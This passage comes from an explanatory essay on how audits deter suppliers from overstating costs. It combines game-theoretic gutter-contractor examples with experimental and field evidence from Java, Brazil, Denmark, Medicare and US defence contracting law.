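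With the 90% chance of return, the theory predicts that firms break the rules whenever they are in the lenient group, which is 69% of the time. The regulator inspects only 29% of firms in an average period, whereas if it inspected at random with a fine of 300, it would have to inspect two-thirds of them to make any comply.

The students responded to these incentives less sharply than the theory predicts. In the strict group, they should never have broken the rules when the chance of return was 90%, but they did so 37% of the time. When the chance was 10%, they should always have broken them, but did so 81% of the time. Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Risk aversion did not explain the gap. A buyer who audits just often enough to make honesty pay should therefore expect quite a few lies.

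Cason and Gangadharan cite a field study of American pulp and paper mills that found regulators inspected violators more often for one or two quarters. A field study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but the effect was small.

Past offenders can learn to report honestly only while the extra scrutiny lasts. In an earlier tax experiment by Alm and colleagues, people caught cheating were certain to be audited on either their next two reports or their previous ones. Auditing later reports produced less compliance than auditing earlier ones, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for two periods. A buyer who keeps old invoices can audit earlier reports, but a pollution inspector usually can't measure last year's emissions.

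False alarms are a serious problem if firms cannot leave the strictest group. Cason and Gangadharan point out that even a small false alarm rate would eventually put every firm there, including the honest ones.

### Comparing suppliers' reports

A buyer with no record of past behaviour can compare the reports of similar suppliers and concentrate audits on whichever looks most suspicious. *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* (Oestreich, 2012) applies this to firms that report their own pollution. Suppose two firms with the same emissions report 3 million and 9 million litres, and the regulator can audit 4% of firms. It could audit each firm with a probability of 4%. Or it could base the probabilities on the reports, with 6% for the lower report and 2% for the higher one, or 8% and 0%.

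In procurement, the most suspicious report is the highest cost claim. Suppose two contractors do separate jobs for the landlord, both have a true cost of $60, F is $60 and the landlord can afford to audit 30% of claims. If he audits at random, claiming $100 earns each contractor $10 more than the truth on average. Now suppose he audits only the higher claim, with a probability of 60%, and chooses between them by coin toss if they are equal. If both claim $100, either contractor can switch to $99, escape the audit and earn $39 more than by telling the truth. Each has a reason to undercut the other until both are honest, and a contractor who then went back to $100 would lose $20 on average. The landlord gets honest reports with the same number of audits on average.

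Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee proposed a related rule in 2011, in which a regulator focuses audits on the firms whose reports differ most from what it expects. Their theory predicts high compliance even in some cases where random audits would produce none, and their laboratory experiment broadly supported it.

All of this depends on comparing suppliers that are alike. If one contractor honestly reports a cost of $100, another with lower costs can claim $99 and never be audited, while the honest contractor gets all the audits. Oestreich therefore suggests grouping firms by size, products and other visible features before comparing them. Even with similar firms, he finds that auditing only the most suspicious report leads to higher emissions than random auditing, because the firm that pollutes less may also report less. Making the audit probability change more gradually with the reports avoids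 this and, of the three rules he compares, gives firms the strongest incentive to cut emissions.

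## Will suppliers believe that the audit will happen?

If an audit plan makes every contractor honest, the buyer has no reason to pay for the audits once the claims are in. Contractors can predict this, so they stop believing the announcement, and the low-cost ones go back to claiming $100.

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, call such announcements "empty threats". Earlier models of tax evasion mostly treated the audit probability as fixed. Graetz and colleagues made the US tax authority a player with its own interests. The authority decides whether an audit is worth the expense only after the taxpayer has reported an income. It tries to maximise revenue from taxes, interest and penalties, minus the cost of audits.

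In 1989 the political scientist Jeffrey Banks analysed a legislature in a similar position. An agency asks the legislature for a budget, and only the agency knows what its services cost. The legislature can pay for an audit before it responds, but it would have no reason to do so if it expected every request to be honest.

### How much lying remains

Suppose a city housing office buys gutter repairs from 100 contractors, half with a cost of $60 and half with a cost of $100. An audit now costs $10 and always reveals the contractor's true cost. A contractor caught lying repays the $40 overcharge and pays a $60 fine. The office can't commit to an audit plan in advance, so it audits a $100 claim only if it expects to recover at least $10.

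If the office keeps the fines, each lie it exposes brings in $100, and audits pay for themselves once 10% of high claims are false. If nobody lied, the office would stop auditing and everyone would start to lie. If all the low-cost contractors lied, half of the high claims would be false, the office would audit every one, and lying would leave the contractors worse off. The only stable outcome is for exactly 10% of high claims to be false. With fifty honest high claims, that means between five and six false ones, so one low-cost contractor in nine lies. The office audits high claims with a probability of 0.4, because at any other rate the low-cost contractors would either all lie or all tell the truth.

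If the fines go to the city treasury instead, the office recovers only the $40. It then audits only when at least 25% of high claims are false, so one low-cost contractor in three lies. The audit probability is still 0.4.

| Situation | Low-cost contractors who lie | Audits | Cost to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | all | 0 | $2,000 |
| Bound to audit two in five high claims | none | 20 | $200 |
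| Not bound, keeps the fines | 1 in 9 | 22 | $222 |
| Not bound, fines go to the treasury | 1 in 3 | 27 | $667 |

*Average results for 100 jobs. The cost is overcharges plus audit fees, minus whatever the office recovers.*

Being unable to commit to auditing costs the office only $22 if it keeps the fines, but $467 if it doesn't. The city as a whole does better than the last row shows, because its treasury collects about $400 in fines.

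If the fine rises to $160 and the treasury takes it, the office audits half as often, but one in three still lies. Cheaper audits reduce lying without changing the audit rate. This happens because the office audits just often enough to make contractors indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so the audit rate depends on what contractors lose if caught. Contractors, in turn, lie just often enough to make the office indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so the rate of lying depends on what the office gains from an audit. If audits cost more than $20, an office that didn't keep the fines would never audit, even if every low-cost contractor lied.

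In *Costly State Verification and Management Control Systems*, Banerjee, Sen and Srikant (2018) tested this kind of equilibrium on 58 business students in Calcutta. One player saw whether a project had earned money and could falsely claim that it had earned nothing, and a partner could pay to check. When the project could earn 100, theory predicted that cutting the cost of a check from 35 to 20 would reduce lying from 54% to 25% and leave the rate of checking at 50%. In the experiment, neither rate changed. In a second group, which played for 150, the cheaper check did reduce lying. When the same players faced different costs and penalties, most of the predicted changes appeared, though the amount of lying often differed from the prediction. A buyer can therefore rely on the theory more to predict whether lying will rise or fall than to predict how much lying there will be.

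Some suppliers never lie. Graetz and colleagues distinguish "habitual compliers", who report correctly whatever the odds, from strategic taxpayers, who weigh the gain against the risk. The head of the US tax authority feared at the time that the habitually honest were becoming rarer. *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* (1983) finds that this would not change total compliance, because each strategic taxpayer would lie less often. The same adjustment happens in the gutter example. If half of the low-cost contractors are always honest, the others lie two times in nine instead of one, and the office still sees 10% false claims. But if fewer than one in nine low-cost contractors are willing to lie, all of those who are willing do so, and the office never audits.

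### Changing the contract

The buyer can also change what it orders. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) works out the best contract for a buyer that can't commit to an audit. Under this contract, the supplier earns no information rent, whether its cost is high or low. The buyer orders more from a high-cost supplier than it would if it knew the cost, and it audits more often than a buyer that can commit.

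Ordering more is surprising because a buyer without audits cuts orders from suppliers that claim high costs. The gutter example suggests a reason. Suppose the fines go to the treasury and each job covers two gutters, which a single $10 audit can check. Exposing a lie now recovers $80, so the office is willing to audit when only 12.5% of high claims are false, and the share of low-cost contractors who lie falls from one in three to one in seven. The larger job also makes a lie more profitable, so the audit probability rises from 40% to 57%. Ordering more therefore makes the audit threat more credible, but the buyer pays for some work that it values at less than the cost.

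### Making the promise binding

One way to make an announced audit credible is to give the decision to someone who wants to audit. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) show that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment if it hands its audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on totals that the public can observe. It does worse if it keeps control of the audits and commits itself to the same totals.

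The housing office could pay an inspection firm $11 for each audit it completes, covering up to two in five high claims. The firm would then gain from auditing even if it never found a lie. Paying the firm for what it finds would bring back the original problem. If the firm received half of each $100 recovered and paid for its own audits, it would audit only when at least 20% of high claims were false, and one in four low-cost contractors would lie.

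Delegating the audit also gives the supplier someone to bribe. A contractor whose lie is about to cost him $100 could offer the inspector $50 to overlook it, far more than the $11 fee. A larger fine would make him willing to offer more. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor can be completely useless if suppliers can compromise its independence fairly easily, even when the penalties for fraud are very stiff. They use this result to explain why buyers want independent external auditors.

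Reserving a budget for audits is simpler. If the office has $200 that it can't spend on anything else, cancelling an audit saves it nothing, so even a small chance of finding a lie is reason enough to go ahead. This works only if the restriction is real. An office that can move its inspectors to other duties still gains by skipping audits.

Random audits are hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell whether the buyer has followed the plan. If the office audits none of five high claims, it may have broken its promise, but an honest lottery that gives each claim a 40% chance of audit would produce the same result about 8% of the time. A public draw, like the lotteries Brazil used to choose municipalities for audit, removes the doubt about selection because everyone can see which claims were drawn. They can also ask for the reports later. But the draw can't show whether the inspector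 did the inspection or just signed the form.

A court can enforce a duty to audit only if it can check whether the buyer has complied. Contracts often give the buyer a right to audit without setting how often it must do so, which leaves it free never to audit. A duty to audit every claim of $100 would be easy to enforce, but in the example it would require fifty audits, costing $500 in total. That is worthwhile for an office that would otherwise lose $667, but not for one that keeps its fines and would otherwise lose $222.

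Buyers may not want to commit themselves in advance, even when doing so would benefit them. In another part of their experiment, Banerjee and colleagues let managers buy a technology that made misreporting impossible. Many preferred to keep deciding when to check, even where the technology was more efficient. Their subordinates then lied more often than the theory predicted, and the managers checked more often.

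In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) proposes a more elaborate remedy. The supplier reports its cost to a mediator, who picks a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. The buyer sees the contract but not the report, and then decides whether to audit. In the gutter example, the mediator might give the $100 contract to everyone who reports a high cost and to a randomly chosen one in nine of those who report a low cost. The office would know that 10% of its $100 contracts had gone to low-cost contractors, so it would have a reason to audit even though nobody had lied to the mediator.

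Pollrich shows that a mediator can generally do better than a menu of contracts from which the supplier chooses directly. He suggests that negotiated rulemaking, in which a regulator and the affected firms draft a rule together, could serve as the mediator. But the buyer and the supplier both have to trust the mediator to conduct the random draw fairly and keep the reports secret. A public office might also struggle to explain why it paid $100 to a contractor who had admitted to a cost of $60.

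Reputation may be enough for a buyer that will be around for a long time. *Audits as Signals* says that the commitment problem vanishes for a bureau that continues to exist, because people treat what it does today as its announcement for tomorrow. The example supports a weaker claim. Suppose the office buys 100 repairs a year, and contractors never trust it again if it skips its audits. Skipping them saves $200 once. If the office keeps the fines it collects, losing contractors' trust costs it $22 in every later year, so it audits as promised only if a dollar next year is worth at least 90 cents to it today. If the treasury takes the fines, the loss is $467 a year, and 30 cents is enough. Reputation therefore works best for buyers that would lose the most without it. In either case, it works only if contractors find out that the audits didn't happen, and many audits are confidential.

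### How large a budget makes the threat credible?

A buyer that can't commit might still deter lying just by having enough money to respond to it. Jalota, Tsao and Pavone (2026), in *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs*, study an administrator who sees each claim for aid before deciding whether to audit it. The administrator keeps the fines and wants to minimise overpayments plus the net cost of audits. If low and high claimants are equally common, their upper limit on the probability that a low claimant lies is:

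c / (F − c + G)

Here c is the cost of an audit and G is the gain from an undetected lie. With the housing office's numbers, this is 10/(60 − 10 + 40), or one in nine, as before.

However, their administrator carries out no audits at all in equilibrium. Claimants expect the administrator to respond to any change in how often they lie, so they lie just rarely enough that an audit isn't worth its cost. The administrator needs only enough money to make that response believable. A sufficient budget is:

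c × G / (G + F)

The housing office needs a budget of $4, enough for a 40% chance of a single audit. If there are only two possible costs, it needs about $3.56. These totals cover all 100 contractors, because a contractor who decides to lie more often expects the office to spend its whole budget auditing him. If ten contractors collude, the office needs ten times as much.

It is hard to believe that $4 would keep 100 contractors honest, because the model assumes that the office knows how often each contractor lies, and a single claim of $100 doesn't reveal that. The assumption is more plausible for a benefits office that sees the same people every month. If claimants instead take the audit plan as given, the result of Das and colleagues for fixed budgets applies, and the office would need more than forty audits, or $400, to rule out an outcome in which everyone lies. The hundredfold difference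 in cost comes mostly from what suppliers think the buyer can see.

Jalota and colleagues apply their model to a programme that paid the commuting costs of federal employees in Washington, D.C. Investigators had found that about $1 million of the $4 million claimed by 4,000 employees in 2006 was potentially fraudulent, or roughly $83,000 a month. The model uses true monthly costs of $50 or $105 and a fine of $300. If an audit costs $75, the formulas limit overpayments to about $46,500 a month, and an audit budget of about $1,740 is enough even if groups of 150 employees collude. Nearly all of the remaining cost is fraud that isn't worth auditing. These figures come from a simulation, so they can't show whether real commuters would have found such a small budget threatening.

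### When the auditor's ability is secret

Suppliers may believe that an audit will happen and still doubt that it will find anything. *Audits as Signals* studies bureaus that can commit to an audit rate but whose ability is hidden from taxpayers. Strong bureaus always discover the truth when they audit, and weak ones never do.

In its example, a high-income taxpayer owes 11 and a low-income taxpayer owes 5, so a false low report saves 6. The penalty for a lie is 6.5. If everyone knew that the bureau was strong, it would have to audit 48% of low reports to keep people honest. If one bureau in five is weak, the required rate rises to 60%. This doubt has the same effect as a detection rate of 0.8, so in the gutter example it would raise the required audit probability from 40% to 50%.

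A weak bureau benefits from this confusion. It can get honest reports by announcing the same audit rate as a strong bureau, even though its audits are worthless. This deception forces the strong bureau to audit more, so it may try to set itself apart. Suppose one taxpayer in five has a high income and an audit costs 2.5. A strong bureau that audits half of the low reports collects 5.2 per taxpayer after costs, while a bureau known to be weak collects 5. If the strong bureau audits 60% instead, it also collects 5, and a weak bureau no longer gains by copying it. The additional audits catch nobody, and an overseer could easily mistake them for waste. Expensive offices can also set a strong bureau apart, although incompetent bureaus also have them.

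Higher penalties can reduce honest reporting. In the example, once the penalty exceeds 6.5, a strong bureau earns more by auditing less, letting some people lie and collecting the fines. Weak bureaus sometimes copy the lower audit rate, so taxpayers become less sure which type of bureau they face, and fewer of them report honestly. Letting the housing office keep its fines reduced lying because the office otherwise had too little reason to audit. But a bureau that can commit to an audit rate and depends on fines for revenue may prefer that some people lie.

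The article suggests that bank regulators could use such uncertainty to get honest reports from banks whose risks they may be unable to measure. Relying on this is risky because the article's model includes only one report. A bank that reports repeatedly could submit a false report, go unpunished and learn that the regulator was bluffing.

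## Do people claim less when told they may be audited?

The strongest evidence comes mostly from experiments that raised the threat of an audit for a randomly chosen group. The subjects were mostly officials, hospitals and taxpayers, and few of them closely resemble our gutter contractor.

### When the audit is certain

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected village team ran each project on a government grant of about $8,800. The team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for all the money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects.

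In 283 of the villages, officials learned at a planning meeting that the agency would definitely audit them. They had already fixed the design and budget but hadn't bought anything yet. The agency confirmed the audit by letter and audited one village in each subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real. Auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting, so a dishonest official risked public disgrace. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4% chance of an audit. Olken assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other because officials who saw auditors in the next village might have expected an audit too.

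A village team can steal by paying for fewer rocks than it reports. To measure this theft, Olken sent his own engineers to every village once the road was finished, without telling the villages in advance. They dug ten holes in each road to measure the layers of material, and asked suppliers about prices and workers about their earnings. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

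In villages with the usual risk of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 17 points. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other small works, the effect was 9.1 points, with a standard error of 4.3. A stricter comparison, made only within the groups of subdistricts he had randomised together, barely changed the second estimate but cut the first to 4.8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The threat of an audit probably reduced theft, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

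These villages had to account for the whole grant, so they couldn't claim less in total, and being honest meant spending more on the road. Olken's estimates suggest they did, although the increase in actual spending was not statistically significant. The teams had exaggerated quantities rather than prices, probably because an auditor can easily look up the price of gravel. Villages audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their audit, so the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from any corrections the auditors ordered.

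Olken estimated that the threat of an audit reduced theft by $468 per village, while an audit cost $335. He suspected that an audit probability of 25% or 50% might have achieved most of the benefit more cheaply.

### When the risk is one in four

Zamboni and Litschig (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested the effect of a 25% audit risk on municipalities in Brazil. They designed the experiment with the federal audit agency, which was already choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. In May 2009 the agency drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Other municipalities had about a 5% chance of being audited over the same year.

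When the year ended, Zamboni and Litschig compared the findings from those 30 audits with those from audits of 90 low-risk municipalities the same spring. In procurement, they counted purchases in which officials had faked a tender, favoured a firm, overpaid or split an order to avoid a competitive procedure.

In the low-risk municipalities, 19% of the audited money was involved in corruption of this kind. The share was 10.5 percentage points lower in the high-risk ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 17 points. Auditors found evidence of corruption in 32% of individual purchases in the low-risk group, and the share was 15 points lower in the high-risk group, with an interval of 5 to 25 points. Because auditors rarely recorded how much money was lost, Zamboni and Litschig usually counted the whole sum under inspection as involved in corruption, rather than only the amount stolen.

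The improvement came mostly from purchases in which officials could restrict who competed, for example by inviting bids only from firms they chose. In the group with low audit risk, 37% of these purchases showed signs of corruption, and the higher audit risk cut that by 19 points. Auctions open to any firm had a lower starting rate of 20%. The estimated fall there was 6 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, so the data are consistent with anything from a large fall to a small rise.

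Zamboni and Litschig calculate that the policy saved about $6 million, even assuming that only a tenth of the money involved in corruption was wasted. The 24 extra audits cost $1.2 million, so they would have lost money only if the wasted share was below about 2%.

### Why the same threat works on some claims and not others

The Brazilian audits covered much more than procurement, and the higher audit risk had no visible effect in the other areas. In the low-risk municipalities, half of households reported that community health workers visited them less often than the required once a month. Of those who had needed a doctor at the local health post, 22% had not been able to see one. The high-risk municipalities did no better on either measure, but the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for monthly visits runs from a 21-point improvement to a 21-point deterioration, so the study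 could have missed a useful effect.

The audits also covered a cash benefit for poor families, where there was less wrongdoing to deter. About 15% of families in the low-risk group received an amount that didn't fit their income. The higher risk of audit changed that share by somewhere between a fall of 6 percentage points and a rise of 7.

Zamboni and Litschig explain the differences with a model in which people weigh what they gain from cheating against the chance and severity of punishment. Raising the audit probability helps only if an audit makes punishment much more likely. Procurement officials have to document each step of a purchase, so an auditor can collect evidence that stands up in court, and a guilty official faces fines or prison. At a health post, patients may say that nobody was there while staff say somebody was, and the auditor can't tell who is right. An absent nurse can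 at worst lose her job. With the cash benefit, programme managers and neighbours can already see how many children a family has, so a family that lies runs a high risk of being caught with or without an audit.

This explanation fits the earlier formulas well. At the health posts, both the detection rate and the penalty were low, so raising p achieved little. But Zamboni and Litschig did not vary the penalties or the quality of the evidence, and these activities differ in other ways. For instance, only the mayors received the letter, and a nurse may never have heard about it. Zamboni and Litschig doubt that this fully explains the difference, since mayors are usually involved in hiring both health workers and procurement staff.

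Weak evidence also helps explain why, in Java, almost a fifth of the money was missing even where an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural. In 38% of villages the team had not followed the tendering rules, and in 17% it lacked receipts. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone stole the cement. Olken concluded that few if any cases would have supported a prosecution. As in the gutter example, when detection is this weak, even auditing every claim may not be enough to prevent misreporting.

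The size of the penalty also seems to have mattered in Java. Olken's estimates imply that the audit threat reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced re-election within two years and so had the most to lose from a bad report.

### Income that somebody else reports

How much people misreport on their tax returns depends heavily on whether there is an independent record to check against. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

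Employers, banks and other third parties report 95% of Danish income directly to the tax authority. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for that income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports, so the overall rate is about 2%. A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the low overall rate to the difficulty of cheating rather than to moral reluctance.

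The letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report, and the effect was larger when the tax authority had stated a higher audit probability. This difference suggests that people were responding to the chance of an audit, and not just to a stern letter from the tax office. Kleven and colleagues also found that people the authority had audited reported substantially more of this income the following year, which they attribute to people revising their estimate of how likely the authority is to catch them.

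A threat can also backfire. In a Minnesota experiment that Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian reported in 2001, the state warned a random group of taxpayers by letter that it would examine their next returns closely. People on low and middle incomes reported more than similar taxpayers who got no letter, but high earners reported less. One possible reason is that wealthy people with good advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and start with a low offer. A large contractor with its own lawyers might well treat a disputed cost claim the same way.

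### Deterrence without a fine

The simple theory does not easily explain the Medicare audits described earlier. When an auditor decided that a hospital stay had been unnecessary, the hospital had to return the payment but paid no fine. Repayment alone would not deter the gutter contractor from overcharging unless an audit was certain. Yet hospitals cut their admissions, which produced most of Medicare's savings.

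Repayment can deter a hospital partly because the hospital has already paid to treat the patient. Suppose Medicare pays $6,000 for a stay that costs the hospital $5,000. The hospital gains $1,000 if it keeps the payment and loses $5,000 if Medicare takes it back, so admitting the patient isn't worthwhile if the chance of losing the payment exceeds one in six. If the stay costs $5,900, that threshold falls to one in sixty. Repayment therefore penalizes a supplier for work it did but shouldn't have done, but leaves a supplier that bills for work it never did no worse off than if it hadn't billed.

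At the programme's peak, auditors checked 4% of admissions, and in 2011 they demanded money back in 37% of their manual reviews. Together, these figures imply that the average stay had less than a 2% chance of losing its payment. Short stays were riskier, because auditors kept 9–12.5% of the payments they corrected and therefore targeted the most suspicious claims. But short stays were also unusually profitable, so the risk of repayment probably can't explain the whole response. Hospitals may also have worried that auditors would refer them to the authorities for fraud, which auditors could do in serious cases.

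Auditors target suspicious claims, which also makes their effect hard to measure. In a simple comparison, the most wasteful hospitals would have the most audits, which might suggest that audits cause waste. Shi therefore compared neighbouring hospitals with different auditors. She used only the differences in audit rates in 2011, the first year auditors could challenge unnecessary stays, because hospitals' responses affected how often the firms audited them later. The method is convincing for hospitals near a border, but her total of about $9 billion in savings between 2011 and 2015 also assumes that hospitals elsewhere behaved the same way.

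Complying raised hospitals' administrative costs by $178–218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of the increase was a one-off jump in 2011, when the programme expanded. Shi attributes that jump largely to investments such as the software for checking admissions. A buyer who counts only its own audit costs would miss these compliance costs, and suppliers in a competitive market would presumably try to pass some of them on.

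Shi's evidence that patients were not harmed comes from Florida emergency departments, where even patients of medium severity, whose chance of admission fell by as much as 25%, were no more likely to return within thirty days. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the Florida data did not record deaths and a missed diagnosis can take more than a month to cause harm.

### Where the misconduct goes

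People who expect an audit may shift their cheating to things the auditor won't check. The auditors in Java checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. Olken found that the audit threat made relatives of village government officials 8 percentage points (standard error 3.4) more likely to get paid work on the project, compared with other villagers. For relatives of the project head, the figure was 14 points (standard error 6). These effects are large, since only 30% of households had anyone working on the road.

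Olken leans towards the view that officials substituted nepotism for theft, but calls the evidence suggestive. If officials under scrutiny had hired relatives because they wanted workers they could trust, they should also have hired more villagers with many social connections, but they didn't. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

Brazilian mayors had even more room to shift their theft to other money or to a later year. The federal agency audited only certain federal transfers, so officials could have stolen from local taxes instead. They could also have waited until the year of extra audit risk was over. Zamboni and Litschig found no sign of either in how much the municipalities spent or what they spent it on, but without audits of the other money they couldn't rule it out.

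Hiding is a more serious worry in Brazil than in Java, because Zamboni and Litschig had to rely on what the auditors found, whereas Olken's engineers measured theft independently of the auditors. If officials in high-risk municipalities hid corruption more carefully, it would seem to fall even if it hadn't. Zamboni and Litschig checked this by counting only offences that are almost impossible to conceal, such as using an invitation-only procedure for a purchase that was too large for it. These fell as well, so better hiding is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

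It is also unclear how long deterrence lasts. Zamboni and Litschig cite a study of Puerto Rico in which audits shortly before an election reduced corruption by about two-thirds, but the reduction had disappeared by the next round of audits. In the Medicare programme, admissions stayed lower after auditing was scaled back. The software may be part of the reason, since hospitals that have paid for a better way to screen patients have little reason to stop using it. The Java experiment covered a single project, and Olken warns that with repeated audits, villagers might get to know the auditors well enough to bribe them.

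### How close these people are to a supplier

| Setting | Audit risk | What the auditor could check against | Equivalent in the gutter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village roads, Java | Raised from 4% to 100% | Accounts, receipts and the finished road | Did the contractor install what he billed for? |
| Municipal purchasing, Brazil | Raised from 5% to 25% a year | Tender documents | Did the landlord's own agent choose the contractor fairly? |
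| Health posts, Brazil | Raised from 5% to 25% a year | Patients' accounts | Did the contractor turn up? |
| Hospital stays, United States | About 4% of admissions at the peak | Medical records | Did the gutter need repairing? |
| Tax returns, Denmark | Stated in the letter | Third-party reports for 95% of income | What did the job cost the contractor? |

Larger increases in the announced risk of an audit did not always have larger effects. A rise of 20 percentage points cut corruption in Brazilian procurement by about half, while a rise of 96 points cut missing spending in Java by less than a third. The two outcomes are too different to compare strictly, but the contrast is what one would expect if the Brazilian auditors could prove more and the courts could punish more. A buyer with money for either more audits or better records should probably consider better records first.

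The evidence from the villages and hospitals is the most relevant to suppliers who overbill. A village team that reports rocks it never bought is acting like a builder who bills for them, although the team was spending a fixed grant and couldn't keep an honest surplus as profit. Hospitals do supply a public buyer, but Medicare pays a set price for each diagnosis, so a hospital has no need to exaggerate its costs. Medicare's audits check whether the work was necessary.

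Danish taxpayers with income that nobody else reports are the closest match to contractors whose costs can't be observed. Both know a figure that the other side can't see, and both gain by misstating it. The 37% evasion rate shows how strong the temptation can be, and the response to the letters shows that the threat of an audit can reduce evasion. For a contractor, the equivalent of a third-party report would be an invoice from an independent supplier or a payroll record held by a bank. No such record exists for the contractor's own hours or for materials bought from a relative.

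Taxpayers and hospitals also can't change the price when the risk of an audit goes up, because the tax authority sets the rate and Medicare sets the payment. A contractor who bids for a job can respond to the same risk by bidding higher.

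## What happens to bids and prices when suppliers face an audit?

A contractor who expects an audit may bid lower or higher. If his cost is $60 and he had planned to ask for $100, the threat of an audit gives him a reason to ask for less. If his cost really is $100, the audit only makes the job more expensive for him. Suppose he spends $5 on records for the auditor and loses an average of $2 to false alarms. He then needs $107 to break even, so the landlord pays for part of the audit through the price.

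The paperwork for an audit may deter some contractors from bidding. In the earlier example of an open auction, the landlord pays $80 on average with three bidders and $90 with two. If one of three bidders drops out, the audit has to save him $10 on average just to make up for the higher price.

To separate these effects, a researcher would have to know each supplier's true cost, announce audits to a random selection of suppliers and record every bid, including the losing ones. True costs are the hardest to get outside a laboratory, because suppliers hide them from researchers as well as buyers. The Brazilian experiment announced audits at random, but to mayors instead of bidders. A study of hospitals in Buenos Aires recorded prices, but did not have random announcements or the suppliers' costs. A study of US federal contracts used a legal threshold instead of random selection, and did not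 analyse bid prices.

### Hospital prices in Buenos Aires

In 1996 the city of Buenos Aires began a crackdown on corruption in its public hospitals. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tracked what the hospitals paid for basic supplies. It covered products that hardly vary in quality, so a high price was unlikely to mean a better product. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their level before the crackdown.

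In the first phase, when officials could expect the closest scrutiny, their pay made no difference to prices. Later, when scrutiny was less intense, higher pay was associated with lower prices. This fits the earlier formulas, because a well-paid official loses more if he is dismissed, and the size of the penalty matters most when an audit is unlikely.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared prices with those before the crackdown, so other changes in the market could explain part of the fall. The crackdown also threatened the officials who bought the supplies more than the firms that sold them. Suppliers may have charged less because officials stopped taking bribes or started comparing offers, which could happen even if suppliers did not fear an audit of their own costs.

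### A law that makes suppliers show their costs

The US Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act, now officially called the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data law, in 1962 after scandals in which officials and suppliers had colluded over prices. It covers large contracts that the government negotiates with a supplier when it doesn't expect competing bids, but exempts products that already have a competitive commercial market. As Nathan (2024) explains in *Show Your Hand*, the supplier must disclose all the facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the price significantly, including its accounts, quotes from its own vendors and the facts behind its estimates of future costs. It must also certify that the data are accurate, complete and current.

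For defence contracts signed after 30 June 2026, the law applies above $10 million, up from $2.5 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Officials can still ask for cost information on smaller contracts, but the supplier doesn't have to certify it. The separate statute for civilian agencies has a threshold of $2 million (Counsel Stack, *41 U.S.C. § 3502*).

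Suppose a contractor is the only bidder for a $12 million building and does not disclose a $1 million discount from his steel supplier. Under the defence statute in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, data are defective if they were inaccurate, incomplete or out of date when the two sides agreed on the price. If an audit exposes the discount, the government cuts the price by the amount the omission added, here $1 million, and charges interest on any overpayment. If the contractor withheld the discount knowingly, he owes another $1 million.

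The penalty F for a deliberate lie is therefore about as large as the gain from it. By the earlier formula, the government has to audit half of all such contracts to make lying unprofitable, if its auditors always find the discount. If they find it only half the time, the government has to audit every contract. If the government can't prove that the contractor acted knowingly, he only has to return the money with interest, so he loses almost nothing by lying.

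A lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which prohibits false statements to the government about contracts, can raise the penalty. If the court awards triple damages, the contractor pays $3 million in all, and auditing one contract in three is enough to deter him.

Under the statute, the contractor also can't argue that he was the only possible supplier and would have got the same price anyway, or that officials should have noticed the error. But he can defend himself by showing that the government didn't rely on the defective data, so an official who collects the data and never reads them could weaken the government's case.

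A supplier caught cheating might also lose future contracts, but this threat seems weaker in practice than in the earlier example of repeat business. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, studied firms that whistleblowers had accused of defrauding the US government. Federal agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with these firms. They replaced about 14% of the firms' cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the supplier's costs and add a profit, with fixed-price contracts. Agencies may have had good reason to keep buying, since some of the accusations may have been false, but suppliers still have little reason to fear losing business.

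Honest cost data don't guarantee a low price either. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the prices the military paid TransDigm for aircraft spare parts. Inside Government Contracts' *Cost or Pricing Data* reports that the company and the contracting officials had fully complied with the law, but the inspector general concluded that TransDigm had earned excess profit on most of the parts. A supplier can charge a high price without submitting the defective data that the law punishes.

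### Contracts just above the threshold

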